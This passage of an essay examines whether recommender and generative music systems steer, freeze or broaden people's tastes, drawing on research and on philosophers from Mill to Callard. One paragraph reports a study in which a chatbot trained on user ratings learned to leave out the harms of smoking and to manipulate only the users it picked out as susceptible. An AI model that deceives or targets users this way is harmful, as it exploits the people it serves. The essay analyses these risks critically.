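Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to detect steering before releasing a system. A company's logs record what it showed people and what they chose, but not their tastes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate a user's taste at the next step from the history so far. They assumed a rule linking taste to choice and trained the network until its estimates, passed through that rule, predicted the choices in the logs.

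The network can then simulate users. A proposed recommender offers a set of options, the network simulates a choice, both go into the history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how tastes would change under a recommender that no real user has used.

The next step is to put a price on the movement. Carroll and colleagues choose a "safe" path for the user's taste, *u*<sup>safe</sup>, and add up how much more the chosen items are worth by the taste the system induced than by the safe one:

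*D = Σ (x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t</sub> · u<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>)*

If the original taste of the viewer above is treated as the safe one, 20 narrow items give *D* = 16 − 10 = 6, and the varied feed gives 0. The researchers use their two baselines, the user's initial taste and her taste under random recommendations, as safe paths. Their penalized recommender scores each chosen item by both of these and by her current taste, and maximizes the sum of the three values with equal weight.

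They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable in two regions of taste, so a recommender could get more engagement there. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards the region that produced less engagement of the two. The long-horizon recommender drove them to the other region, and a short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The table gives the average totals over a simulated run.

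| Recommender | Value by current taste (engagement) | Value by initial taste | Value by taste under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as only slightly lower, but a company that sells advertising might consider the loss large.

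These figures show that the method can detect and restrain steering, but they are little evidence of how often steering happens. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would manipulate users, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like that. The learned user model was also too optimistic. For an unpenalized system trained in simulation, it estimated the value, measured by the tastes users would have under random recommendations, at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. The model still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, so it may be accurate enough to choose between them, but not to judge whether either is safe.

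The result also depends on the baseline, which is how the viewer's taste would have developed under random recommendations. If it would have stayed broad, the penalized total over 20 items is 16 + 10 + 10 = 36 for the narrow feed and 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 for the varied one, so the penalty exactly cancels the gain from steering. Over 40 items the narrow feed again scores higher, 74 to 72, unless the designers increase the penalty's weight. If random recommendations would also have narrowed her taste after five items, and a viewer with narrow tastes plays 40% of varied items, the totals become 42 for the narrow feed and 33 for the varied one. Whether the policy looks acceptable therefore depends on what would have happened without it, even when its effect on the viewer is the same.

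Generated media make the baseline harder to define. A generator has no catalogue from which to draw a random song, so someone must decide what mixture of songs counts as random. That decision also determines what counts as natural change in Ines's taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and in total over a period. This would allow some change without requiring anyone to classify each shift as good or bad. The budget still needs a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that the appropriate baseline varies with a person's culture and stage of development.

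### Tests on generative models and on real users

The closest test of the incentive on a generative model used chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

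This is closer to steering than the researchers' other settings, where the chatbot mostly flattered opinions users already held or lied about a failed booking. They concede that the smoking set-up is unrealistic, and another of their results may matter more in practice. When only 2% of simulated users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and treated everyone else normally. Averaging across all users could easily hide this kind of harm. Safety training during the process had limited effect, and filtering the training data sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

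Studies with people have tested the effect of exposure, not of the incentive. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

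Nobody had trained these chatbots to produce that shift, so it is relevant to the worry about unintended change. However, the shift may reflect learning rather than a change of taste. Some participants may have discovered that the AI was better at listening than they expected, much as a viewer learns that she likes a genre by trying it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hale and Summerfield (2025) ran randomized trials with 3,534 people, varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, users' desire to continue diverged from their enjoyment. A moderate level of relationship-seeking produced the most appeal and attachment, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. A service that tuned for appeal would probably choose that moderate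 level, although here the researchers set the level themselves.

Other researchers are building systems that steer people's tastes on purpose. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service that has bought an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs listeners for it. The system takes a target item chosen by the platform and plans up to ten recommendations leading towards it, each close enough to the user's current taste for them to accept. To interest a science-fiction fan in comedy, it might recommend *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. Its training rewards it when users accept the recommendations along the way and when their predicted interest in the target rises. A generator could make the intermediate items itself, such as a song halfway between Ines's ballads and a dance track.

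### Whether real systems plan far enough ahead and know enough

Skeptics can reply that most real systems optimize over too short a period to steer tastes. Cunningham and colleagues found that platforms usually decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks. In the viewer's case, if it takes *N* items to narrow her taste, steering is worthwhile only when the system counts results over more than 4*N*/3 items. Almost any system could therefore steer a taste that changes over an afternoon. If the change took a year, the system would have to count results for more than sixteen months, and steering would look like a loss in a two-week test. The objection is therefore strong for lasting tastes that form slowly but weak for quick changes.

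A system trained only on immediate reward can still learn to give some of it up for a larger reward later. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that is revealed to the learner. They built a test in which an action lowered the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. Learners trained only on the immediate reward almost never took it. They then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often took the action, although their own training objective had not changed. In a toy news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further.

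A company that tests several versions of its recommender and keeps the winner runs something like this outer loop. A two-week test can't favour a version for a change in taste that takes a year, but it can preserve a change that has already happened. Once the viewer plays 90% of narrow items and 40% of varied ones, even the shortest test will favour the narrow feed.

Lock-in can also happen without any planning. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a platform that retrains its generator on the outputs users pick, while users' preferences move towards what the generator makes. In a simple version with two styles, each round of retraining changes the odds that the next song is dance:

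*new odds = old odds × e<sup>d</sup>*

Here *d* measures how far the listener leans towards dance over folk. Suppose the generator starts with equal shares, *d* starts at 0.1, and after each round *d* moves halfway towards the difference between the two styles' shares. Dance makes up about 62% of the output after five rounds and 91% after ten, even though neither the generator nor the listener plans ahead. If her taste had stayed fixed, dance would have reached 73% after ten rounds.

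Wei and colleagues prove that when a platform trains only on such picks, any item with a sufficient initial advantage eventually takes over. Mixing in enough outside data, such as new human recordings, leads instead to a single stable outcome that doesn't depend on the starting point. They confirmed the pattern with image and text models, but they assumed rather than measured that preferences drift. In an earlier model from Facebook (2021), users are also assumed to drift slightly towards recommendations that already suit them.

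Feedback narrows some systems' recommendations more than others'. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran recommenders for 15 rounds with language models playing the users. Systems that generate item codes narrowed what users saw, but less than older designs did. These systems still pick existing products rather than create new ones, and the study measured what users were shown, not whether their tastes changed.

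Real systems may need little information about people to steer them, contrary to the other half of the objection. Suppose only some viewers' tastes narrow after five narrow items, and the system detects which viewers have changed and returns the rest to the varied feed. Over 20 items, steering then does better than the varied feed if more than one viewer in nine changes. If the system cannot tell them apart and shows everyone narrow items, more than one in three must change.

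But learning to steer is harder than this arithmetic suggests. In Krueger and colleagues' toy recommender, the outer loop increased drift only among learners whose predictions were more than 60% accurate. Hou, Mei and colleagues set out to build a system that steers users, but their first attempt, which used standard reinforcement learning, failed. Longer paths earned more reward on average, so the system learned to give everyone nearly identical paths of the maximum length. They had to redesign the training before the system found good paths for individual users.

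Success in simulation may also not carry over to real users. Live experiments are expensive, so researchers often train such systems on simulators built from logs, as in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026). Hou, Mei and colleagues also use one, a recommender that predicts a user's next choice from past ones. It may predict more interest in comedy after *Zootopia* because the film changes people's tastes, or because people who choose it already liked comedy. If the second explanation is right, a system trained on this pattern would score well in simulation without changing real users' tastes. Real users can also refuse what they are offered, which *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) includes in its model of opinion drift.

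A generator with live users could avoid the problem with logs. It could make slightly different versions of a song, assign them at random to similar listeners and record how the listeners' later choices differ. The results would show which songs change people's choices, and a service might run such tests routinely just to find out which songs people like.

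## The case that easy satisfaction would keep tastes from growing

A music generator that never steered its listeners' tastes could still harm them by leaving those tastes unchanged. If Ines always gets a song she enjoys straight away, she has little reason to sit through one she doesn't understand yet, and she may never acquire the tastes that such songs would have given her.

In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the novelist and marketing researcher Samsun Knight illustrates the worry with hip-hop. The genre grew out of parties like the one DJ Kool Herc played in the Bronx in August 1973, where he looped the percussion breaks from funk records. Radio stations largely avoided hip-hop for years, and it took two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Knight asks what would have happened if a recommender had controlled all music discovery in 1978. In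 his scenario, the recommender tries early hip-hop on listeners used to disco and funk, few of them like it, and the recommender stops promoting it. Its prediction is accurate, but those listeners might have come to love the music after hearing much more of it.

Radio programmers made a similar mistake, but hip-hop survived because people could hear it elsewhere. The danger therefore depends on whether one system controls most of what people hear.

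### Enjoyment that rises and then falls

Knight develops the argument mathematically in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste* (2026). The model starts from consumption capital but adds that too much of the same experience makes a style stale. Enjoyment thus follows an inverted U as familiarity grows. A simple way to write the idea is

*engagement = q + g(k)*

where *q* is the quality of the music, *k* is the listener's familiarity with the style, and *g* first rises and then falls. The platform records only the sum. If Ines skips a hip-hop track, the track may be bad, or she may not have heard enough hip-hop to appreciate it. If she plays a folk song to the end, it may be excellent or merely easy to follow.

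Suppose a session with a familiar style gives Ines 0.70 units of enjoyment, and each further session gives 0.02 less than the last, down to 0.40. A new style gives her 0.30 at first, but each further session gives 0.05 more, up to 0.90.

| Sessions counted | Familiar style only | New style only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 5.25 |
| 13 | 7.54 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 18.4 | 32.1 |

From the seventh session, she enjoys the new style more than she would have enjoyed another session of the old one. But her total enjoyment of the new style doesn't pass the old style's total until the thirteenth session, because she enjoyed the early sessions less. If she heard the new style once a week, a two-week test would record 0.65 for the new style against 1.38 for the old, and the company would drop the new one.

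This is the first of two mechanisms in Knight's model. Even a platform that knows exactly how familiarity affects its listeners will explore too little if it counts results over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years.

The harm from short-sightedness depends on how far ahead the service looks. A service that compared the next ten sessions of each style would choose the familiar one at first, but after five evenings, the next ten familiar sessions would be worth only 5.1, and the service would switch to the new style. A service that compared only the next session of each would never switch, because the familiar style never falls below 0.40 and the new one starts at 0.30.

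### Predictions that confirm themselves

The second mechanism is that a platform may treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality when its own past recommendations helped to produce that engagement. Suppose the service rates each style by Ines's latest session with it, and rates the untried style at 0.30, which is what her first session would give. It plays the familiar style every night. Once her enjoyment has settled at 0.40, the service predicts it correctly every time, but has no data showing that she could have reached 0.90.

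Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The predictions are accurate as long as the platform keeps behaving as it does, so better accuracy on those data can't reveal the error. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, explains that this kind of curator eventually stops exploring. It can also get caught in what Knight calls straddling, alternating between a good item it has played until the listener is sick of it and a poor item it plays just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never collects evidence that a rest would restore the listener's enjoyment of the good one.

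Knight suggests that superhero films may have followed the same pattern. Studios kept making more of them because they were popular, until audiences tired of them. In 2025, for the first time since 2011, none grossed more than $700 million worldwide. This decline fits the model, but weaker films or stronger competition would also explain it.

### How a less accurate system can do better

Knight's most surprising result is that moderate errors in prediction can raise listeners' long-run welfare. Because of these errors, listeners hear overplayed music less often, and unfamiliar music has a chance to become familiar. Too many errors reduce welfare again, because the system then makes little use of its information about listeners.

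The example above shows both effects. Suppose the service follows the same rule as before, but sometimes mistakenly plays the style it rates lower.

| When the service plays the lower-rated style | Ines's total over 100 sessions |
|---|---|
| Never | 42.4 |
| Every fifth session | 72.5 |
| Every second session | 63.5 |

With a mistake every fifth session, Ines has heard the new style four times by session 20. Her enjoyment of it has reached 0.45, while her enjoyment of the familiar style has fallen to 0.40, so the service now rates the new style higher and selects it by design. More frequent mistakes would develop her taste for the new style sooner but would also keep returning her to the familiar one. A service with a perfect model of her responses and a long enough planning horizon would do better than any of these, since playing only the new style would give 86.1. Mistakes help only because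 the service plans over too short a period or has a wrong model of what causes engagement.

Knight's result is theoretical. Dolan notes that the study had no human participants and that Knight checked the proofs with 1,000 simulated runs. The simulated listeners tire of old styles and warm to new ones because Knight built them that way. The model shows that accurate prediction and poor welfare can go together, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do or how much noise Spotify would need. A direct test would take years, so Dolan suggests comparing streaming records from before and after services adopted close targeting to see whether people began to tire of music faster. That would be useful, although many other things about streaming changed over the same years.

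The advice could be taken too far. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, modelled listeners, Spotify's recommendations and rights holders' decisions to release songs, and estimated that fully random recommendations would lower consumer welfare by about 2% because fewer songs would enter the market. Knight also expects complete randomness to do harm. The loss Schnidman estimated may not carry over to generated music, though. He puts the fixed cost of a song that enters Spotify's Top 200 at $1.9 million, and a generator wouldn't need to recover anything like that from each song it made for Ines.

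Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) raise a similar worry with a different model in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*. They treat taste as something people learn by balancing the comfort of the familiar against the reward of the new. In their simulation, algorithmic curation reduced the diversity of listening once it passed a sharp threshold, and cultural capital partly protected listeners. They also conclude that people's choices are an unreliable guide to how well a music market serves them, because preferences adapt to a poor environment. If they are right, asking Ines whether she is satisfied would not help much, because she wouldn't miss a style she had never learned to appreciate.

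### When a longer horizon is both the cure and the danger

Counting results over a longer period is the obvious remedy for short-sightedness, but it also made steering the viewer worthwhile in the previous section's example.

In both cases, the system accepts lower enjoyment or fewer plays now for more later, so the total score alone doesn't distinguish educating someone from capturing her. Judging by the original taste doesn't separate the cases either. Carroll and colleagues' measure of induced shift, with the original taste treated as the safe one, was 6 for the viewer's 20 narrow items and is 14.1 − 6 = 8.1 for Ines's first 20 sessions of the new style. A penalty strict enough to protect the viewer would therefore also discourage the service from teaching Ines anything.

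To reconcile the two, designers would have to specify more than how far ahead the system looks. They could also check what the user loses in exchange for the later gain. The viewer came to play more of one genre but fewer varied items. Ines gains a style and, if rest restores her enjoyment as Knight assumes, keeps the old one. Designers could have her rate the same broad set of songs before and after to see whether the range of music she enjoys had grown or shrunk. This wouldn't settle every case, because someone who learns to love jazz may find her old favourites thin and not regret it. Whether she should count that as a loss is a question about endorsement, which the next section discusses.

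Designers could also have the algorithm look only a few sessions ahead. The company would reserve a fixed share of the queue for unfamiliar songs, without choosing them for their later effect on engagement, and the algorithm would fill the rest. In the example with a mistake every fifth session, the service looked only one session ahead, yet Ines still learned the new style. This design would create no incentive to steer listeners' tastes in one direction over another. The company could then compare groups of listeners after a year to see whether the policy worked.

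But if it kept whichever version retained the most listeners, it would restore the incentive through the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues tested. To avoid this, the yearly comparison would have to measure something other than engagement, such as that range of enjoyment.

### Cross on aesthetic autonomy

Streaming gives people far more music and film than they could ever try, and platforms present recommenders as the solution. The philosopher Anthony Cross argues in *Algorithmic Recommendation and Aesthetic Flourishing*, an article in the Journal of Aesthetics and Art Criticism, that relying too heavily on recommenders can diminish people's aesthetic autonomy, reduce their exploration, and leave them less satisfied overall.

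Cross traces this largely to the most popular systems' aim of captivating users. They recommend content, and ways of engaging with it, that are attractive and easy at first but eventually reshape people's "aesthetic personalities" and tie them more closely to the platform. On Cross's account, stagnation is therefore connected to steering, because a year with a feed that never requires effort changes what kind of listener Ines is.

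In *Captivating algorithms*, Seaver (2018) did fieldwork with developers of recommender systems in the United States and found that they tended to describe their purpose as "hooking" people. This is some evidence of what developers aim to do, but it doesn't show that they succeed or that users' personalities change as a result.

Autonomy, in the ordinary sense of choosing and judging for oneself, supports an objection that Knight's model leaves out. Suppose a service with a very long horizon taught Ines to like hip-hop, then jazz, then opera, and she enjoyed each more than the last. She would enjoy herself more than in any of the tables above, but she would have done little of the choosing. Someone who values autonomy could object to that, even though someone who cares only about enjoyment would not.

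However, people have always looked to critics and other tastemakers in forming their tastes, as Arielli (2018) points out in *Taste and the algorithm*, and platforms have given many people a kind of guidance that was once a privilege. Arielli compares an algorithm to a telescope, which extends what a person can see, but worries that the telescope is turning round to observe and transform its user. The comparison seems fair for systems that learn from behaviour. A critic who recommends a difficult record usually gives reasons that Ines can disagree with, whereas a queue that adjusts to her skips gives her none.

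Arielli also describes how Spotify's taste profiles scored listeners on traits such as "freshness", the level of novelty they prefer. In Knight's terms, this invites the mistake about causes. If the feed has given Ines nothing but folk for a year, a low novelty score may reflect the feed more than her taste, and a service that treats the score as her preference will give her more folk.

A different reply questions whether tastes ought to keep growing. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, challenges the common view that people should develop a sensibility that gives them sweeping access to aesthetic value, partly because this ideal threatens their meaningful attachments to particular poems, paintings and songs. Someone who spends thirty years with folk music has not obviously failed at anything. This is a good answer to anyone who treats breadth as a duty, but a weaker answer to Knight,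 whose listener loses enjoyment by her own standards when her music goes stale. A lifelong folk listener also needs songs that are hard at first if she is to go deeper into folk.

### Whether generation makes this worse

A catalogue has the accidental benefit of running out. Once Ines has heard the best folk recordings, the service has to offer her weaker ones or try a related style. Knight already expects larger catalogues to make the problem worse, because a platform can cycle efficiently through a narrow set of familiar content. A generator is the extreme case, since it can make new folk songs indefinitely.

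It could also vary them just enough to prevent boredom. Suppose this kept Ines's enjoyment of the familiar style at 0.70 per session indefinitely. Over forty sessions, she would get 28 units of enjoyment, compared with 18.4 when the style goes stale and 32.1 from the new style. The new style would take 20 sessions to catch up instead of 13. The service that compared the next ten sessions switched after five evenings in the earlier example, but here it would never switch. A good enough generator would remove the boredom that pushes both listeners and services to look elsewhere.

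Yet the same ability could make new styles much easier to learn if the generator made the kind of intermediate songs described in the previous section. Suppose it blends folk and hip-hop so that each session gives Ines enjoyment of 0.60 and teaches her half as much about hip-hop as a session of pure hip-hop would. After 12 blended sessions, she would enjoy hip-hop itself at 0.60, and her enjoyment would then climb to 0.90 as before.

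| Sessions counted | Familiar style, going stale | New style at once | Blended songs, then the new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.1 | 5.25 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 18.4 | 32.1 | 31.35 |

The gradual route does almost no worse in a ten-session test and achieves nearly all of the long-run gain. Kool Herc's sets arguably offered such a route, because he made a new sound out of funk records.

These numbers are based on the assumption that blended songs teach the new style. The songs might instead replace it with a milder version that keeps the beat and leaves out the difficult parts. A service rewarded for immediate enjoyment would have no incentive to move on from the blend while it still pleased Ines. Generation therefore makes it easier to learn a style gradually but also more comfortable to avoid learning it. Which happens depends on what the service is rewarded for.

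### Exploring on purpose

Knight recommends that platforms evaluate over longer periods, model a listener's familiarity as partly the result of what they have played her, and commit to more exploration than seems optimal. The last change is probably the easiest to adopt because it doesn't require a model of how taste develops.

The commitment matters because a company that judged the feature by ten-session tests would remove it every time. When the service plays the new style every fifth session, Ines is 0.41 units worse off after ten sessions than with the familiar style alone. By session 20 the gap has shrunk to 0.1, and from then on she gains.

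*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical study, proposes a related remedy for a simpler problem. It considers a platform that offers popular and niche items and doesn't know which type a given user would value more. Ranking by predicted engagement shows everyone only the popular type, because that type does better on average. The study's alternative is to recommend one item of each type first, then adapt to what the platform learns. This works well for finding a taste that someone already has, but the platform would have to wait longer for a taste that takes a dozen sessions to form.

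Acquiring a taste also takes repetition, which random variety doesn't provide. Suppose the service gives Ines a different unfamiliar style every fifth session, twenty styles in all, and each is worth 0.30 on first hearing. Over 100 sessions she gets 40.4, less than the 42.4 she would get with no exploration, because she never hears any of the twenty often enough to like it. This is a problem for proposals that rely on chance alone. Krook (2025), in *Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms*, takes the randomness of the early internet as a model. Chance can introduce Ines to music she would like immediately, but a service designed to teach her to like a difficult style would have to keep playing it.

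Somebody then has to decide which style to keep playing, and a company with a jazz catalogue to promote would have a commercial reason to choose jazz. Research on recommenders offers little help with that decision. *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content* observes that many studies have documented which genres and creators recommenders favour but give no guidance on what good curation would be.

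Letting the listener decide would avoid some of these problems and answer part of Cross's complaint. Spotify's Taste Profile now lets some Premium subscribers describe what they want to hear next, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). With a generator, Ines could ask for a month of songs that led her gradually from folk into hip-hop, which would give the service permission to play songs she didn't enjoy yet. But she could only ask for a style she had heard of, and what Kool Herc was playing in 1973 didn't have a name yet.

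## The case for judging a new taste by whether its owner endorses it

Ines never chose to love folk music. She may have picked it up from her parents' records, and nobody thinks this makes her love of it suspect. Every taste has a cause, so defenders of the fourth view don't object to a change in taste merely because a generator caused it. They ask how the change came about and whether the person endorses the result.

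We can test this view by imagining two versions of the same year. In both, the service leads Ines away from her usual folk without telling her. In the jazz year, it plays her free jazz. She finds it difficult for months, but by December she loves it and still enjoys folk. In the clip year, it plays her twenty-second clips of the most intense moments in songs, and by December she wants nothing else and finds whole songs tedious. In both years, she tells a friend in December that she is happy with her taste. Most people would probably welcome the jazz year and regret the clip year, but it is harder to justify the difference without assuming that jazz is better than clips.

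### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, but he argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who have experienced both and are equally capable of enjoying them. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is higher in quality. If the judges disagree, the majority decides.

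In the jazz year, Ines qualifies as a judge of jazz and folk because she still enjoys both. In the clip year, her preference for clips doesn't count because she can no longer enjoy whole songs, though she remembers them. Mill, who expected such cases, called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that can die from mere lack of use. He believed that people who devote themselves entirely to inferior pleasures have usually lost the ability to enjoy anything else.

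This makes the test hard to refute. If someone who knows both songs and clips prefers clips, a follower of Mill can always reply that she must have lost her capacity for songs. Researchers would have to measure that capacity separately, for example by having listeners rate whole songs and counting only the votes of those who still enjoy them. Mill's test also fits poorly with the endorsement view, since a majority of judges could overrule Ines however carefully she had reflected. And because the test compares pleasures, it would favour jazz just as much if the service had tricked her into liking it.

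### Elster on sour grapes, and Colburn's repair

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choices when people tend to adjust their wants to what they can get. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who considers only the fox's present wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, even though he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls wants shaped this way adaptive preferences.

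Ines's taste for clips would be adaptive, in Elster's sense, if she came to disdain whole songs because the service had stopped offering them. It would not be adaptive if she lost interest in whole songs even though they were always easy to play. Her love of jazz would be partly adaptive if the service had hidden the folk music. Elster's concept therefore covers one bad way of forming a taste, which could occur in either year, and it does not apply to the clip year if the service removed nothing.

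Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her wants to fit her circumstances. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never finds a satisfactory way to separate the two. Awareness alone can't distinguish them, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the wish to sleep at night. Colburn instead defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge the thing valuable if she reflected on it, and her reflection must be free of influences that would stop the decision from being hers.

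Covert influence violates the independence condition. Colburn calls an influence covert if it could explain a person's preference only if it were hidden from her. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. A viewer who finds out may still want ice cream, but the explanation changes. Either she has her own reasons for wanting it, or she now regards the desire as an unwelcome craving.

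Suppose Ines learns in December what the service did. In the jazz year, it played her gradually harder music until she could follow it. She loves jazz because she can hear the players answering one another, and she still has that reason after learning how she came to like it. In the clip year, the service had found that cutting each clip just before the tune resolved made her reach for the next. If she concludes that she never really liked the clips, the influence was covert. But she might not mind, and might give good reasons for liking them anyway, in which case her taste would pass Colburn's test. Her taste for jazz would not fail the test merely because the service didn't tell her what it was doing, since Colburn distinguishes covert influences from those a person hasn't noticed.

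### Callard on learning to value something new

A person may want to love free jazz before she can see its value, so that value can't yet be her reason for listening. In an interview that Leiter Reports excerpted in *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), Callard illustrates this problem with someone deciding whether to take a music appreciation class. She says people can act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which are rational even though the person knows they are not quite the right ones. The would-be jazz lover might start listening because a friend loves jazz and she suspects she is missing something. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) explains that such a person is aware that her appreciation is defective and feels a need to improve it.

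Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this aspiration. An aspirant acquires new values through her own work, although a teacher may help. Callard separates aspiration from two other kinds of change. In self-cultivation, a person acquires skills or desires that serve values she already has. In the second kind, someone or something else changes her values for her.

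The jazz year looks worse by Callard's distinction than by Mill's test. Ines had no sense of missing anything and no aim to improve, so the service changed her taste for her, just as it did in the clip year. The distinction doesn't by itself make such a change bad, and children presumably acquire many of their first values this way. But if Ines noticed in March that the jazz was starting to make sense and decided to persist, the later part of the change was more her own.

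It is harder to imagine aspiring to a taste for clips, because a newcomer grasps nearly everything in a twenty-second climax the first time. A songwriter studying hooks might be an exception.

### Weighing one self against another

Suppose Ines knew in January how each year would change her. She would have to choose between the year she wants now and the year she would later be glad of. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice rate each option by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value it.

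The following made-up values for a month of listening show how the rule works.

| Taste doing the judging | Usual folk | New music |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 2 |
| December, jazz year | 5 | 8 |
| December, clip year | 1 | 8 |

A year of folk is worth 60 by Ines's January taste, which she would then keep. A year of the new music is worth 24 by her January taste and 96 by her December taste. Leaving past selves aside, if the December self gets weight *w*, the new music is worth

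*24(1 − w) + 96w*

This is more than 60 if *w* is greater than one half. The threshold is the same for jazz and for clips, even though Ines keeps her enjoyment of folk in one year and loses most of it in the other. She could give the clip-loving self less weight because it has less in common with who she is now. That seems defensible, but then the moral conclusion depends mostly on how she chooses the weights.

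The rule is also vulnerable to a powerful generator. If the service made clips so intense that a month of them was worth 20 by her December taste, a weight of just over one sixth would justify the change.

The economists Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman use similar weights in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2019), but they use them to explain what people do. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Mindset flexibility is how much weight someone gives to the worldview she expects to have, compared with her present one. With the values above, Ines would accept either change if her flexibility exceeded one half, and refuse both if it were lower. But the theory is about someone who anticipates the change and chooses it. The service gave Ines no such choice in either year, so her December tastes are not chosen preferences in this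 sense, whatever she thinks of them now.

### Eight standards for an AI system

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe eight standards, which they call "notions of alignment", each specifying whose evaluation the system should maximize. The table applies them to Ines, assuming her taste changes after three months of the new music and would have stayed the same without it.

| Notion | Which taste judges | What the service should do |
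|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has at each moment | Change her taste (78 to 60) |
| Final reward | The one she ends up with | Change her taste (96 to 60) |
| Initial reward | The one she started with | Keep playing folk (60 to 24) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Keep playing folk (60 to 24) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has at each moment, provided her taste develops as it would have without the system | Keep playing folk |
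| Myopic reward | Her present one, looking one month ahead | Keep playing folk (5 to 2) |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Keep playing folk |

Every row applies to both years. Every notion except privileged reward either allows the service to turn Ines into someone who wants only clips or prevents it from teaching her jazz. Privileged reward can distinguish the two cases, but only because the designers have already decided which taste is better.

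Final reward is the most permissive. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues' example, exposure to conspiracy theories is worth −100 to Bob before he converts and 100 afterwards. Under real-time reward, converting him produces a net gain only from the third step. Under final reward, it produces one immediately, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. They compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

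The more cautious notions can still produce unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. An assistant that maximizes initial reward would turn him into a poet and keep him at it, even though he would hate the life once he had it. Natural shifts reward has the same flaw, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It also misses improvements that a person wouldn't reach alone. Ines, for example, might never have found free jazz on her own.

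Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, so doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the examples that Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider. Optimizing myopic reward might favor the wrong taste in Ines's case, because jazz does badly in the first month, when it is difficult, while clips are easy. If novelty made the first month of clips worth 6, a system looking one month ahead would pick them over folk.

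ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every taste the person could come to have. Among such policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one taste without making it worse for another. This protects Ines in January as well as in December, but it also rules out a year of jazz, which scores 24 under her January taste against 60 for folk. A service could also get around the condition by generating folk worth 8 a month for six months and then switching to clips for the other six. The year would then score 48 + 12 = 60 under her January taste, the same as doing nothing, so the condition would no longer protect her from the clips.

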